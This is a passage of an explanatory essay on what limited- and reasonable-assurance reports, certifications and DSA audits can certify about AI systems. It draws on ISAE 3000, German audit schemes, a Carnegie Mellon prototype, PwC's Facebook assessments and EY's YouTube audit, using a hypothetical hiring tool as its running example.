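# Limited-assurance testing of AI systems and what the reports can certify

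## What a limited-assurance report says and does not say

Limited assurance is an accountancy term for a modest level of checking. An independent professional checks information that a company has prepared, doing less work than a full audit would need, and reports whether they found anything to suggest that the information is materially wrong. Accountants do this for listed companies' half-year accounts and for non-financial information such as a company's carbon footprint, and they have begun to do it for AI systems.

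Buyers can seldom look inside an AI system, and the people whose job applications or loan requests it sorts have even less chance to. Companies that sell AI therefore offer evidence from a third party, such as an assurance report, a certificate, or an audit opinion. New York City requires an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools, and the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be checked against the Act's own requirements. The work behind these documents varies widely. Most of it consists of checking procedures or taking a few stated measurements, and it seldom supports a guarantee about how a system will treat anyone.

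Suppose a software company sells a tool that reads job applications and scores each applicant from 0 to 100. An employer buys it and interviews only the applicants with the highest scores. The seller says the tool is fair. Both the employer and the applicants, who probably never see their scores, would like to know whether that is true.

### The parts of an assurance engagement

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's (IAASB) *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) covers assurance on anything other than past financial statements. It requires an engagement to have at least three parties. The responsible party, here the seller, answers for the thing being examined. The practitioner gathers evidence and reports. The intended users are the people the practitioner expects to rely on the report, such as employers thinking of buying the tool. The seller may commission the work on its own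 product and may be one of the intended users, but not the only one.

Job applicants have a weaker claim to be intended users of the report. Where a report could reach a large and varied public, the practitioner may limit the intended users to "major stakeholders with significant and common interests". A practitioner could therefore properly write a report on the hiring tool without considering rejected applicants as readers.

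The practitioner also needs a subject matter and criteria to measure it against. The IAASB separates the underlying subject matter (how the tool treats applicants) from the information about it (the seller's statement that the tool shortlists men and women at similar rates). In an attestation engagement, the seller does the measuring and the practitioner checks the seller's statement, whereas in a direct engagement the practitioner does the measuring instead of the seller.

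Criteria must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral, understandable and available to the intended users. "Vague descriptions of expectations" do not qualify, so a practitioner could not give assurance on the bare claim that the tool is fair. Somebody has to choose a measure of fairness first, and that choice can determine whether the tool passes. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 200 of the men and 300 of the women could do the job well. The tool shortlists 200 men and 200 women, including 150 capable applicants of each sex. A capable man therefore had a 75% chance of being shortlisted, and a capable woman had a 50% chance. The tool passes if the criterion is equal selection rates for all men and women who apply, but fails if the criterion is equal chances for capable applicants.

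The engagement requires evidence and a written conclusion. Under the standard, a practitioner may issue a symbol, such as a badge for the seller's website, only if a full written report is readily available alongside it.

### Reasonable and limited assurance

The standard has two levels of assurance, which differ in engagement risk. This is its term for the risk that the practitioner reaches an inappropriate conclusion when the information is materially wrong.

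| | Reasonable assurance | Limited assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining risk of a wrong conclusion | "an acceptably low level" | Higher, but acceptable in the circumstances |
| Evidence | Enough to support a positive opinion | Less: fewer or different tests, smaller samples |
| Model conclusion on compliance with a law | "In our opinion, the entity has complied, in all material respects, with XYZ law" | "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" there was a material breach of that law |

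Unlike a reasonable-assurance conclusion, which is a statement about the company, a limited-assurance conclusion is closer to a statement about the practitioner's search. Its worth depends on how hard the practitioner looked, so the report must include a summary of the work and a warning that the assurance is "substantially lower" than a reasonable-assurance engagement would have given.

Limited assurance does not tolerate bigger errors than reasonable assurance. The IAASB applies the same threshold to both, under which an error is material if it could reasonably be expected to influence the users' decisions. If something suggests a material error, the practitioner has to keep gathering evidence until they can confirm or dismiss the suspicion. A practitioner who cannot find enough evidence for reasonable assurance may not switch to limited assurance for that reason.

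The amount of assurance a limited-assurance report gives is hard to specify. The practitioner must aim for a "meaningful" level, which can range from just above "clearly more than inconsequential" to just below reasonable assurance and ordinarily can't be expressed as a number. ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, explains why the range is so wide outside finance. An accountant who reviews half-year accounts already knows the company from its annual audit and works from double-entry books, where records can be checked against each other, whereas a carbon footprint may come from one employee's spreadsheet. A seller's fairness figures for a hiring tool are probably closer to that spreadsheet than to the company's accounts.

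Reasonable assurance also falls short of certainty, because practitioners test samples and use judgement, and much of their evidence is "persuasive rather than conclusive". They may also depend on specialists, and probably will when the subject is a machine-learning system, but they remain solely responsible for the conclusion. The IAASB (2026) has amended the standard to match new ethical rules on using external experts. According to WPK, the German chamber of public accountants, the changes apply to assurance engagements beginning on or after 15 December 2026.

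### A strict sense and a loose one

People who write about AI use these words much more loosely. ACCA and EY's *AI assessments*, a 2025 policy paper by an accountants' professional body and an accounting firm, found that policy texts used "assurance", "audit" and "certification" interchangeably. Strictly, "limited assurance" means the kind of engagement just described, with an independent practitioner, suitable criteria, enough evidence and a conclusion in the prescribed form. But the term can also be used loosely for any report on an AI system whose issuer disclaims a guarantee.

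Many AI testing schemes provide assurance only in the loose sense. AI Verify, Singapore's voluntary testing framework, comes with a disclaimer of that sort, and the AI Assurance Levels, a scale for outside reviews of companies building the most capable AI models, use the word "assurance" in their own way. ACCA and EY note that some assessments give no conclusion, only a summary of the procedures performed. Accountants classify such work separately, as an agreed-upon procedures engagement, in which they carry out steps agreed with the client and report the facts they find. The IAASB's accompanying framework advises practitioners to leave the words "assurance", "audit" and "review" out of a report where they could mislead, but this guidance doesn't apply to testing companies outside the profession.

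A loose report can be more informative than a strict one. If a software laboratory runs the hiring tool on 50,000 applications and publishes the results with a disclaimer, an employer may learn more from them than from an accountant's strict limited-assurance report on whether the seller has a fairness policy. But readers can be misled if they mistake one kind of report for the other. Auditors use the term "expectation gap" for the difference between the assurance readers think a report provides and the assurance it does provide. ACCA and EY urge policymakers to address such gaps for AI.

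### The vocabulary of certification

A second set of terms comes from the testing of manufactured goods. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary that two international standards organisations maintain jointly, defines conformity assessment as a demonstration that something meets specified requirements. The thing assessed can be a product, a process, a person, an organisation or a claim, so a reader of a certificate has to find out which it was. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024), a technical report from the European standards bodies, lists one standard for certifying management systems and another for certifying products. A management-system certificate could cover how the seller runs its AI projects even if nobody had tested the hiring tool.

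The vocabulary also sorts assessments by who does them. According to NIST, the US standards agency, the first party is generally the supplier, the second party is generally the purchaser or user, and the third party is independent of both. A seller testing its own tool for bias is doing first-party work, and an employer trying the tool on old applications before buying is doing second-party work. ISO/IEC also count regulators and consumer groups as second parties because they represent users' interests. The category depends on who controls the work rather than who pays for it, so a test that a consultant runs on the seller's behalf and under the seller's control is still first-party.

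Testing means determining a characteristic by a set procedure, such as the share of women whom the tool shortlists from a given file of applications. Inspection means examining the object and deciding whether it meets the requirements, sometimes using professional judgement. An audit gathers information and evaluates how far the requirements are met. Certification is a third party's statement that they are met; if the seller makes the statement, it is called a declaration. According to a matrix in StandardsPortal's *Conformity Assessment Approaches*, a guide to these terms, a manufacturer may test and inspect its own product but may not certify it.

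At the next level up, an accreditation body attests that a laboratory or certifier is competent, impartial and consistent in particular kinds of work. CEN-CENELEC describe this as "the last level of public control in the conformity assessment system". Accreditation is a safeguard against incompetent certifiers, but the accreditation body makes no finding about the hiring tool itself.

Issuers repeat some of the checks to keep a certificate valid, which is called surveillance. They can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the object no longer meets the requirements. According to a note in the ISO/IEC vocabulary, a statement of conformity does not by itself give the buyer a contractual or other legal guarantee.

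### Processes, outcomes and dates

Both vocabularies allow two different kinds of examination. A process check establishes, usually from documents, that a procedure exists or that people followed it. An outcome test measures what the system does. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, gives an example of each: verifying that a company has set up a risk management system, and measuring disparities in a system's outcomes. ACCA and EY divide AI assessments into governance, conformity and performance assessments. Governance assessments are mainly process checks, and performance assessments are outcome tests. A conformity assessment can be either, depending on what the relevant law or standard requires.

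A sound process makes a good outcome more likely but does not prove it. The seller's staff could hold every meeting their fairness policy prescribes and still release a tool that rejects older applicants too often. Outcome tests, however, cover only what somebody thought to measure. A test of selection rates by sex would not reveal that a tool misreads foreign qualifications, but a company with a working complaints process might hear about it. For much the same reason, Bogen warns against pursuing specific measurements at the expense of broader inquiry.

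Both kinds of report are limited in time. A practitioner who reports on a process for the year to June ordinarily gives no conclusion on whether it will keep working in July, and has no duty to carry out further procedures after signing. ISO/IEC make a similar distinction between verification, which confirms that a claim about existing events or results is true, and validation, which provides the weaker confirmation that a claim about an intended future use is plausible.

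The limits of a report matter more for AI systems because both the software and the applicants can change. Sellers release new versions, and ACCA and EY point out that model drift, a change in a model's results over time, can leave an assessment outdated and misleading. A tool tested on graduates may also behave differently with warehouse workers. Bogen asks assessors to disclose their methods, their assumptions and the version they examined. If the version is missing, an employer cannot tell whether the report covers the software on offer.

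### Five claims about one hiring tool

The seller could make any of the following claims in a brochure, and a hurried buyer might read them all as "it is fair", though they require quite different evidence.

1. "We have a fairness policy." The assessor needs the document, its date and some sign that management approved it. This is the lightest sort of process check, and it leaves open whether anybody reads the policy.

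2. "Last year we tested every version for bias before release." The assessor needs a complete list of versions, the test records for all or a sample of them, and some reason to trust that the list is complete. A practitioner could give reasonable or limited assurance on this claim. It is still a claim about process, since the tests may have come out badly.

3. "Version 3.2 shortlisted women and men at similar rates last year." Only an outcome test will do. The assessor needs the applications, the scores, the cut-off that the employer used, reliable data on applicants' sex, and a definition of "similar" that somebody fixed before the test. The numbers must also be large enough. With 20 women in the sample, one more or one fewer on the shortlist moves their rate by five percentage points. A good result would not extend to age, disability or ethnic origin, or to version 3.3.

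4. "It will shortlist fairly at your company." This is a forecast, so the most an assessor can offer in advance is validation. The best evidence would be a trial on that employer's own past applicants, for the jobs it means to fill and at the cut-off it means to use, with further measurements once the tool is in service.

5. "It will not discriminate against you." The claim concerns one person and the future, and group rates cannot settle it. A tool can shortlist women and men equally often and still mark down one woman because maternity leave left a gap in her work record. Afterwards, an investigator could rerun her application with the gap filled in, compare the scores and ask the employer how much weight the score carried. None of that evidence exists before she applies. The seller could write the promise into a contract, which might give somebody a remedy if it failed, but it would then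 be a term of sale with no assessor's finding behind it.

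## Accountants' assurance reports on AI systems

Suppose the seller of the hiring tool asks an accounting firm to report on the claim that version 3.2 shortlisted women and men at similar rates last year. Under the IAASB's standard, ISAE 3000, the firm goes through the same stages for limited and reasonable assurance. The two levels differ mainly in how closely the firm studies the risks and how much evidence it gathers.

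### Accepting the work

The IAASB lets a practitioner accept a job only if the team is competent, the evidence is likely to be available and there is no reason to doubt the firm's independence. The accountants' ethical code lists threats to independence, including self-interest, familiarity and self-review, which means checking one's own earlier work. A firm that had helped the seller design its fairness tests would face a self-review threat.

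The engagement also needs what the IAASB calls a rational purpose. The practitioner considers who chose the criteria, what the seller wants to leave out, and whether the seller mainly wants to be associated with the firm's name. For a sustainability report, a practitioner might ask whether the company wants assurance on its successful environmental programmes while leaving out bigger ones that did worse. The seller of the hiring tool could do something similar by commissioning a report on results by sex when its own figures for age look bad. If the seller restricts the work so tightly that the firm expects to be unable to reach a conclusion, the firm must decline unless a law requires it to proceed.

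A subject that is unfit for reasonable assurance is also unfit for limited assurance. The IAASB also accepts that a wrong conclusion could harm the intended users so much that only reasonable assurance would be meaningful to them. The users here are employers, however, so an applicant's loss counts in that judgment only if it matters to an employer.

### Choosing the criteria

The firm and the seller then have to define "similar rates". Criteria can come from a law, an expert body, a scholarly journal or a commercial product, or be written for the job. The IAASB presumes that criteria are suitable if they come from a law, or if a recognised body issued them after an open process and they are relevant to what users need to know. Criteria written for the job are not presumed suitable, and they are unsuitable if they produce a misleading report. Agreement from the intended users is desirable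 but not compulsory.

Suppose the two sides agree to divide the share of women shortlisted by the share of men shortlisted, across all complete applications, and to call the rates similar if the result is at least 0.80. The seller reports that 10,000 men and 10,000 women applied, and that the tool shortlisted 2,000 men and 1,800 women. The rates are 20% and 18%, so the ratio is 0.90 and the tool passes.

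Criteria must meet the same standard of suitability at every level of assurance, so a seller can't use weaker criteria by choosing limited assurance. The firm also can't ignore a problem it discovers later, such as the seller having left out everyone who declined to state their sex, which made the ratio look better. If the problem can't be corrected, the firm must consider withdrawing, and if it stays, it must report the problem in its conclusion.

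### How large an error matters

When errors are measured in money, practitioners can usually set a figure for materiality, the point at which an error could influence users' decisions. In one of the IAASB's illustrations, the threshold is 10,000 units, and a possible error of 100 would not generally call for more work. Practitioners can also add up small errors to check whether the total exceeds the threshold.

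Materiality is much harder to judge for bias. Suppose the tool shortlisted 1,700 women and the seller overstated the number by 100. The true ratio is 0.85, which is still a pass, and an employer might buy the tool anyway. The firm could defensibly call the error immaterial, although 100 fewer women reached the shortlist than the seller stated. If the seller had instead reported a ratio of 0.81 when the true ratio was 0.79, the error would have been smaller but would have turned a fail into a pass. Materiality therefore depends on how close the ratio is to the pass mark as well as on the size of the error. The IAASB gives a similar example, in which a test finds a 9% error rate and the criteria permit 10%, and suggests that the practitioner may need to investigate further.

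A correct average can also hide a serious problem. If 9,000 of the women in the seller's original figures were under 50 and 1,000 were older, the tool could have shortlisted 1,800 of the younger women (20%, the same as the men's rate) and none of the older women. The reported ratio of 0.90 would still be accurate. Because materiality relates only to the information that the report covers, the firm would have no misstatement to report.

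Different kinds of harm are also hard to add together. If one figure understates how often the tool rejects women and another overstates how well it reads foreign qualifications, the two errors have no common unit. The IAASB lists qualitative factors, including the number of people affected, whether the error is deliberate and whether it hides a breach of law, but does not say how to weigh them against each other. In its example of a hospital emergency department that meets three criteria for value for money and narrowly misses a fourth, it leaves the overall verdict to professional judgement. That seems tolerable for value for money, where people at least share a rough idea of what they are buying, but two conscientious practitioners could easily reach different conclusions about discrimination.

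Part of the difficulty would remain even if everyone agreed on a numerical threshold for materiality. Materiality depends on the common needs of the intended users as a group, and practitioners ordinarily disregard the effect on particular users whose needs differ. A threshold based on employers' purchasing decisions is therefore a poor measure of harm to applicants.

### Assessing risk and gathering evidence

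At either level of assurance, the practitioner asks the seller's managers whether they know of any actual, suspected or alleged misstatement. The practitioner also asks whether internal auditors have examined the figures and whether outside experts helped to prepare them.

The IAASB describes three risks that can combine to produce a wrong conclusion. Inherent risk is the chance of an error before anybody checks for one, which would be high if the seller guessed applicants' sex from their first names. Control risk is the chance that the seller's own checks miss the error. Detection risk is the chance that the practitioner misses it as well. It is the only one of the three that the practitioner directly influences, and the levels of assurance differ mainly in this risk.

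| | Limited assurance | Reasonable assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Looking for weak points | Identify where a material error is likely, and consider how the seller produced its figures | Assess the risks of material error, study the seller's internal checks and confirm, by more than asking staff, that they exist |
| Testing those checks | Often omitted | Required if the practitioner relies on them, or if other tests could not provide enough evidence |
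| Comparing figures | Look at the direction of trends, perhaps in quarterly totals | Calculate expected figures precisely enough to expose a material error, perhaps month by month |
| Following up an odd result | Asking staff and weighing their answer may be enough | The explanation needs support from other evidence |
| Examining records | Fewer items | More items |

For the hiring tool, limited assurance might consist of interviews with the seller's data team, a comparison of quarterly shortlisting rates and a recalculation of the ratio from a summary table. A practitioner seeking reasonable assurance would probably examine the applications themselves. They could rerun version 3.2 on a sample to see whether it gave the same scores, ask employers to confirm the cut-offs they used, and test whether staff could alter the records afterwards. Both plans are guesses, since the IAASB leaves the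 choice of tests to the practitioner.

The value of a statement that "nothing came to our attention" can depend heavily on the sample size, and the standard sets no minimum. Suppose that 2% of the seller's records show the wrong outcome. A random sample of 30 records has a 55% chance of containing no wrong records (0.98 multiplied by itself 30 times). With 150 records, the chance falls to about 5%. Practitioners who found no wrong records in either sample could truthfully make the same statement, and only a reader who knew the sample size could tell how much comfort to take from it.

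Practitioners may discuss their plan with the seller's managers, but the IAASB warns that too much detail makes the tests predictable. The risk is greater with software than with warehouse stock, because a seller who knew which applications the firm would use in its tests could adjust the tool to do well on them.

### Written representations and the conclusion

Towards the end of an engagement at either level of assurance, the practitioner asks senior managers to sign a letter confirming that they have disclosed all the relevant information they know of and have measured the subject properly against the criteria. The letter is necessary evidence, but even a reliable one doesn't replace any other test. A seller that bought its fairness figures from an outside laboratory might be unable to sign. If managers refuse, or if the practitioner doubts their honesty, the practitioner has to reconsider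 how far to trust everything else they provided.

The practitioner then adds up the errors that the seller has not corrected and chooses a form of conclusion. For a clean limited-assurance conclusion, the firm would state that nothing had come to its attention to suggest that the ratio of 0.90 was materially wrong. For a clean reasonable-assurance conclusion, it would give its opinion that the seller had calculated the ratio properly in all material respects. If one employer's records were missing, the firm could give a qualified conclusion, clean "except for" that employer. It would give an adverse conclusion if material errors affected the seller's statement as a whole. If the firm could not get enough evidence, and the gap was too large for a qualified conclusion, it would disclaim a conclusion or resign.

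A single report can also combine levels of assurance. The firm might give reasonable assurance on the number of applications, which is easy to count, and limited assurance on the ratio. It would not have expressed a view at either level on whether 0.80 was an appropriate pass mark.

### Two German schemes

The Institut der Wirtschaftsprüfer (IDW), Germany's institute of public auditors, issued a draft standard for assurance engagements on AI systems, IDW EPS 861, in 2022. Betriebs-Berater (2022), a German business-law weekly, reported that the draft was meant for engagements separate from the audit of annual accounts, was based on ISAE 3000 and allowed a wide choice of criteria. The final version, IDW PS 861, dates from March 2023.

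*The EU AI Act in conjunction with IDW PS 861* (2024), a summary by the audit firm Rödl & Partner, lists the matters an auditor must assess: ethical and legal requirements, traceability, IT security and performance. The auditor works from a description of the AI system that the company's legal representatives provide. The firm's *AI in Business* (2025) adds that the standard divides a system into five parts: governance and monitoring, data, algorithms and models, the application, and the IT infrastructure. An auditor of the hiring tool would therefore look beyond its scores to matters such as who approves a new version and how a person can step in when the tool goes wrong.

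The company has considerable influence over the criteria it is tested against. PKF Fasselt's *Quality assurance of AI systems*, another firm's account of the standard, defines the ethical criterion as agreement with the law and the company's own indispensable values, and performance as the ability to meet requirements that the company sets. A seller could define good performance as scoring 5,000 applications an hour without a breakdown, and an auditor could confirm that the system does this without learning whether the scores predict anything. ISAE 3000 requires criteria to be relevant and complete, which should prevent the worst cases, but a buyer would still have to read the company's targets before relying heavily on a clean report.

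PKF Fasselt also advertises the audit as a chance to identify risks early and develop ways to reduce them. Clients will probably value that, but a firm that designed a remedy and later gave assurance on it would again face the self-review threat.

The other scheme is the *AI Cloud Service Compliance Criteria Catalogue (AIC4)* (2021) from the BSI, Germany's federal agency for information security. It sets baseline security criteria for AI that customers use over the internet. AIC4 extends C5, an older catalogue for cloud services, and a customer usually needs an audit report on each. Its criteria cover a service from development to operation, and their topics include robustness, performance, data quality, explainability and bias.

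The last heading, bias, could easily mislead an employer. According to BSI's *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services*, the agency's guide to the scheme, AIC4 considers bias only where it affects information security, because the agency has no mandate to judge ethical or moral questions. If the hiring tool ran in the cloud, it could receive an AIC4 report with no adverse findings, even in the section on bias, and still reject women at twice the rate of men. The report also would not establish that the seller handled personal data lawfully.

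The BSI says it is an open question how far anyone can audit robustness or explainability. AIC4 therefore requires a provider to analyse how much explainability its service needs, take suitable measures and document their limits, and the auditor can check that the provider did so. This helps to reconcile the BSI's doubts with its statement in the 2021 summary that independent auditors can reliably assess the baseline. They can reliably assess whether a provider took the required steps, which is much easier than assessing whether a neural network will cope with unusual inputs.

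The BSI doesn't select the auditors or read their reports. The scheme is voluntary and doesn't lead to a certificate. The BSI tells customers to request a report at the outset and at regular intervals, to analyse it in depth, and to bear any remaining risk themselves. A large company with a security department can do this, but a rejected applicant has no obvious way even to obtain the report, since the BSI doesn't collect them.

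AIC4 is also getting old. It was written with image classifiers and ordinary language processing in mind and did not focus on reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward that developers now use heavily for chatbots and AI agents. The BSI has decided not to update the current version while international work on test criteria and methods continues.

### The Carnegie Mellon prototype

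Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), a group at Carnegie Mellon University, have tried to design a form of assurance that examines results as well as procedures. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* borrows the word "assurance" from accounting but redefines it. The paper uses "audit" for an examination of outcomes, usually after a system is in service and often to find fault. "Assurance" covers both outcomes and the process behind them, at any point in a system's life, and aims to help the organisation improve.

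An assessor first identifies, by name, people in six roles: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end-users and members of the communities that the system affects. A chart shows who took part in each stage of the work, from the first decision that AI would be useful to the monitoring of the finished system. The assessor interviews these people using prepared questions and collects data, code, models and documents.

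The assessor next fills in a grid that Kim and colleagues call a maturity matrix. Each row describes one aspect of the system, and the assessor rates the process and the outcome separately as lagging, basic, intermediate or industry-leading. One aspect is whether the system suits the organisation's existing work. The process is rated lagging if the team never considered how staff do the job today, and the outcome is rated lagging if the old way of working is better than the AI on every relevant measure. Because the ratings are separate, the matrix can also record a poor outcome from a carefully planned process.

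From these ratings the assessor gives the whole system one of four final grades:

1. There was not enough access to carry out the evaluation.
2. Access was adequate, but the system falls short of baseline expectations.
3. Access was adequate and the system meets the baseline, but evidence of best practice is lacking.
4. Access was adequate and the system meets best practice and the state of the art.

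The first grade, for inadequate access, is perhaps the most useful idea in the design. An accountant who can't get enough evidence may disclaim a conclusion, but may also resign, and then a buyer may never learn that anyone tried. Publishing the grade would make a seller's refusal visible. It would also distinguish "we could not look" from "we looked and found nothing", which a hurried reader of a limited-assurance report might confuse.

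The standards behind the other grades are less settled. Kim and colleagues drew them from earlier research and their own experience of building AI systems, and they weight all the rows equally. An assessor of a hiring tool could reasonably object to this, because a bad result on unequal treatment of applicants would start with the same weight as a poor fit with office routine.

The researchers tried the method on two real systems. At a large private firm, they interviewed four employees about a tool for tagging business documents, which the firm had already abandoned. At a public agency, they interviewed seven people about a system for allocating housing assistance, which was still being tested. One participant attributed the tagging tool to the firm's eagerness "to show that they're doing something in the AI domain", and there had been little evidence that it would work. Its designer admitted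 to "building something that no one was asking for". At the housing agency, an employee who used the system wanted to know how it affected people but had no way to find out. Three successive teams had worked on the housing system, so some interviewees knew little about the early decisions.

Six outside experts, from finance, car manufacturing and a non-profit organisation, also gave their opinions after a ten-minute presentation. Most thought the method was comprehensive and expected professionals to learn it easily. One found it too general, another thought it less suitable for general-purpose AI, and three worried that assessors would make mistakes or judge inconsistently. One expert could not imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to third-party assurance. Some of the non-technical staff in the trials struggled with the questions, and a housing worker doubted that people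 seeking homes would understand them.

This is a weak test of the method, as Kim and colleagues largely acknowledge. They collected no data on the outcomes of either system, such as records of model performance, so they didn't test the half of the design that distinguishes it from a process check. They interviewed nobody from the affected communities. They also built the first version of the grid partly from interviews about the tagging tool and then applied it to the same tool, so that trial wasn't fully independent. Funding came partly from a university centre sponsored by the accounting firm PwC and partly from public sources.

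Two of the experts urged assessors to form a lasting partnership with the organisation they assess. This makes sense if the aim is improvement, but accountants' ethical code lists familiarity as a threat to independence. An assessor who has spent three years coaching a seller will find it awkward to fail the product.

### PwC and Facebook's privacy programme

PwC's assessments of Facebook, which covered privacy rather than AI, show that a favourable conclusion can coexist with a serious failure. A 2012 order from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, required Facebook to maintain a privacy programme and have an independent professional assess it every two years. In its report for February 2015 to February 2017, PwC concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were operating effectively enough to provide reasonable assurance that users' information was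 protected.

In December 2015, within that period, the *Guardian* reported that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica was using data taken from Facebook. An academic had collected the data through a personality quiz app and passed it on in breach of Facebook's rules. The app gathered information about the people who installed it and about their friends. Facebook demanded that the data be deleted and accepted assurances that it had been. In March 2018 newspapers revealed that the data covered tens of millions of people and that some of it might still exist.

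The dates partly explain the mismatch, because the app collected much of its data in 2014, before the two-year period that PwC assessed. But Facebook learned of the transfer and decided what to do about it during that period.

A higher level of assurance would not have solved the problem, because PwC had already carried out an examination, the American term for work at the reasonable level. PwC used criteria specific to Facebook to examine an assertion by the company's management about a programme that management itself had described. Controls of that kind can work as described even while an outside developer passes the data to someone else. The FTC released the report with many passages blacked out, so the public could not tell from it how PwC had tested Facebook's supervision of outside developers.

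PwC worked under American standards, but the international standard, ISAE 3000, is a useful comparison. The IAASB says a practitioner may learn of a possible material misstatement from external sources, which would include a newspaper report. Whether the reported misuse of data revealed a misstatement would depend on what Facebook's management had asserted. If management had claimed only that certain controls existed and operated, that might still have been true despite the misuse, but a claim that users' data were safe with outside developers would have been hard to defend.

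The FTC's new order of 2019 addressed the weakness by requiring assessors to base their findings on their own fact-gathering, sampling and testing, and not to rely primarily on management's assertions. An auditor who works from a company's description of its AI system, as under IDW PS 861, faces the same temptation to rely on what management says.

### Narrowing the expectation gap

Accountants tend to reply that better wording and criteria can bring readers' expectations closer to what a report provides. The ICAEW advises practitioners to agree the scope of limited assurance with the company or the users, set it out in the contract and describe the work in plain English. Where a law dictates the report's wording and users might misunderstand the conclusion, the IAASB requires the practitioner to refuse the work if extra explanation would not help, unless the law compels them to do it.

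This reply has some force, but it depends on readers being diligent. The IAASB lets practitioners assume, when they judge materiality, that users know the subject reasonably well, study the information with reasonable diligence and understand its uncertainties. A personnel manager comparing five hiring tools in an afternoon may do none of those things. The word "assurance" adds to the difficulty, since a manager who has learned from Kim and colleagues that it includes outcomes could badly misread an accountant's report on a fairness policy.

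There is less agreement about criteria. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) describes auditing for compliance and assurance as a field with few or no agreed practices and standards, and proposes a "criterion audit" modelled partly on financial auditing. Compact's *AI assurance strategies for black box models*, an article for auditors, is more confident. It argues that auditors can already examine AI effectively if they work in a structured way and concentrate on the main risks. Its example is a fictional app that decides on loans. An invented case can show that an auditor would know how to begin, but it can't show that two auditors would reach the same conclusion. This matters because ISAE 3000 requires criteria that let different practitioners measure a subject reasonably consistently. A fairer test would give several firms the same hiring tool and compare their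 conclusions.

Plain wording could still make these reports much more useful at little cost. The firm in the example might write: "We asked the seller's staff how they counted applicants, compared the quarterly totals and recalculated the ratio from a summary table. We did not run the tool, and we did not look at age or disability." An employer could read that in ten seconds and ask the seller for the missing figures.

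## Audits of large online platforms under the EU Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) governs how online services handle illegal content, advertising and risks to their users. It covers the algorithms that rank and recommend material as well as the people who moderate it. The largest services must have an outside audit every year. The audit must provide reasonable assurance, so a company can't choose the cheaper limited assurance instead.

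### What the law requires

The Act requires "very large" platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, to be audited at least once a year. An independent organisation must assess whether each has met its duties under the Act and any codes of conduct it has signed.

The company chooses and pays its auditor, within limits set by Article 37 of the Act. An auditor may not have sold the company other services on the same matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to sell any in the 12 months after it. It may not audit the same company for more than ten years running, and its fee may not depend on the result. It also needs proven expertise in risk management and the technical skill to examine algorithms.

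*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets the detailed rules for these audits and defines reasonable assurance much as accountants do. The company must give the auditor all the data the audit needs, including personal data, and access to its computer systems, test environments, staff and premises. It may not interfere in the choice of samples, and the auditor must attach their contract to the report. An accountant examining a hiring tool would have to negotiate most of these terms.

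For each duty, the auditor reaches one of three conclusions. "Positive" means the company complied. "Positive with comments" means it complied, but the auditor recommends improvements or has remarks on the company's own benchmarks. "Negative" means it did not comply. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion on the Act's duties negative. An auditor who can't reach a conclusion with reasonable assurance has to explain why.

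According to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, companies must publish the audit report three months after the audit, and regulators can take the results into account. Companies may remove confidential passages. They also publish their own risk assessments and an implementation report, in which they respond to the auditor's recommendations. They may reject a recommendation if they give reasons.

### Two duties in the audit of YouTube

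Google (2024) published an audit of YouTube by the accounting firm EY, covering August 2023 to May 2024. The audit examines more than 60 duties, some of which are much easier to check than others.

Article 27 is among the easier duties to audit. It requires a platform to explain in plain language the main parameters of its recommender systems, the software that selects which videos to suggest, and any options users have to change them. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025), a critical review of the first reports, quotes a test directly relevant to this duty, although EY reported it under the duties on systemic risk. EY inspected the documentation and code of YouTube's recommender systems and determined that the main parameters matched those on Google's public information page. Another auditor could repeat that comparison and would probably get the same answer, because a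 mismatch would be easy to see if, for example, the code relied heavily on viewing time and the page didn't mention it.

EY's finding on this point was favourable. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) found that in the next year's audits, 70% of conclusions on the duty to disclose parameters were positive and 30% were positive with comments. Auditors often remarked that companies said too little about how much weight each parameter carried. For example, a user might learn that past viewing affects the suggestions but not whether it matters most.

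Articles 34 and 35 are much more open-ended. Article 34 requires a company to identify and assess "systemic risks" from its platform, including the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, fundamental rights, children and mental well-being. Article 35 requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks. Under the delegated regulation, the auditor must analyse whether the company identified the risks appropriately and whether its measures are effective, partly by comparing how it dealt with each risk before and after introducing the measures.

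Apart from comparing parameters, EY largely examined YouTube's own risk assessment in the tests Holznagel quotes for these two articles. EY inspected how YouTube had scored the probability and severity of each risk, and the reasons it had given. From the documented reasons, EY determined that YouTube had "appropriately identified and assessed" how deliberate manipulation of the service affected its risks. Holznagel found no sign that EY had made its own estimate of the risks or questioned the scoring criteria.

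*What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reviewed all 19 reports from the first year. Only X, formerly Twitter, received negative conclusions on the two articles that set out the main risk duties, and auditors withheld conclusions on four other platforms. YouTube was in neither group, so EY's conclusions on its main risk duties were again favourable, either positive or positive with comments.

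In the same report, EY warned that algorithms may not work consistently as intended and may carry their programmers' biases. It therefore gave no opinion "nor any form of assurance on the design, operation, and monitoring" of YouTube's algorithmic systems. KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements in their audits. EY could argue that it was reporting on a legal duty, not guaranteeing software. That defence is reasonable for Article 34, since a company can assess a risk carefully and still have a faulty recommender. It is much weaker for Article 35, because many of the measures are changes to the algorithm, and it is hard to see how an auditor could call them effective without a view on how the algorithm operates.

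### Why systemic risk resists reasonable assurance

Suppose a video platform changes its recommender to show teenagers fewer videos about self-harm. Of every 100,000 videos that teenagers watch, the platform counts 40 about self-harm before the change and 30 afterwards, a fall of a quarter. But users may have switched to code words that the platform's filters miss, or a news story may have pushed up the earlier figure.

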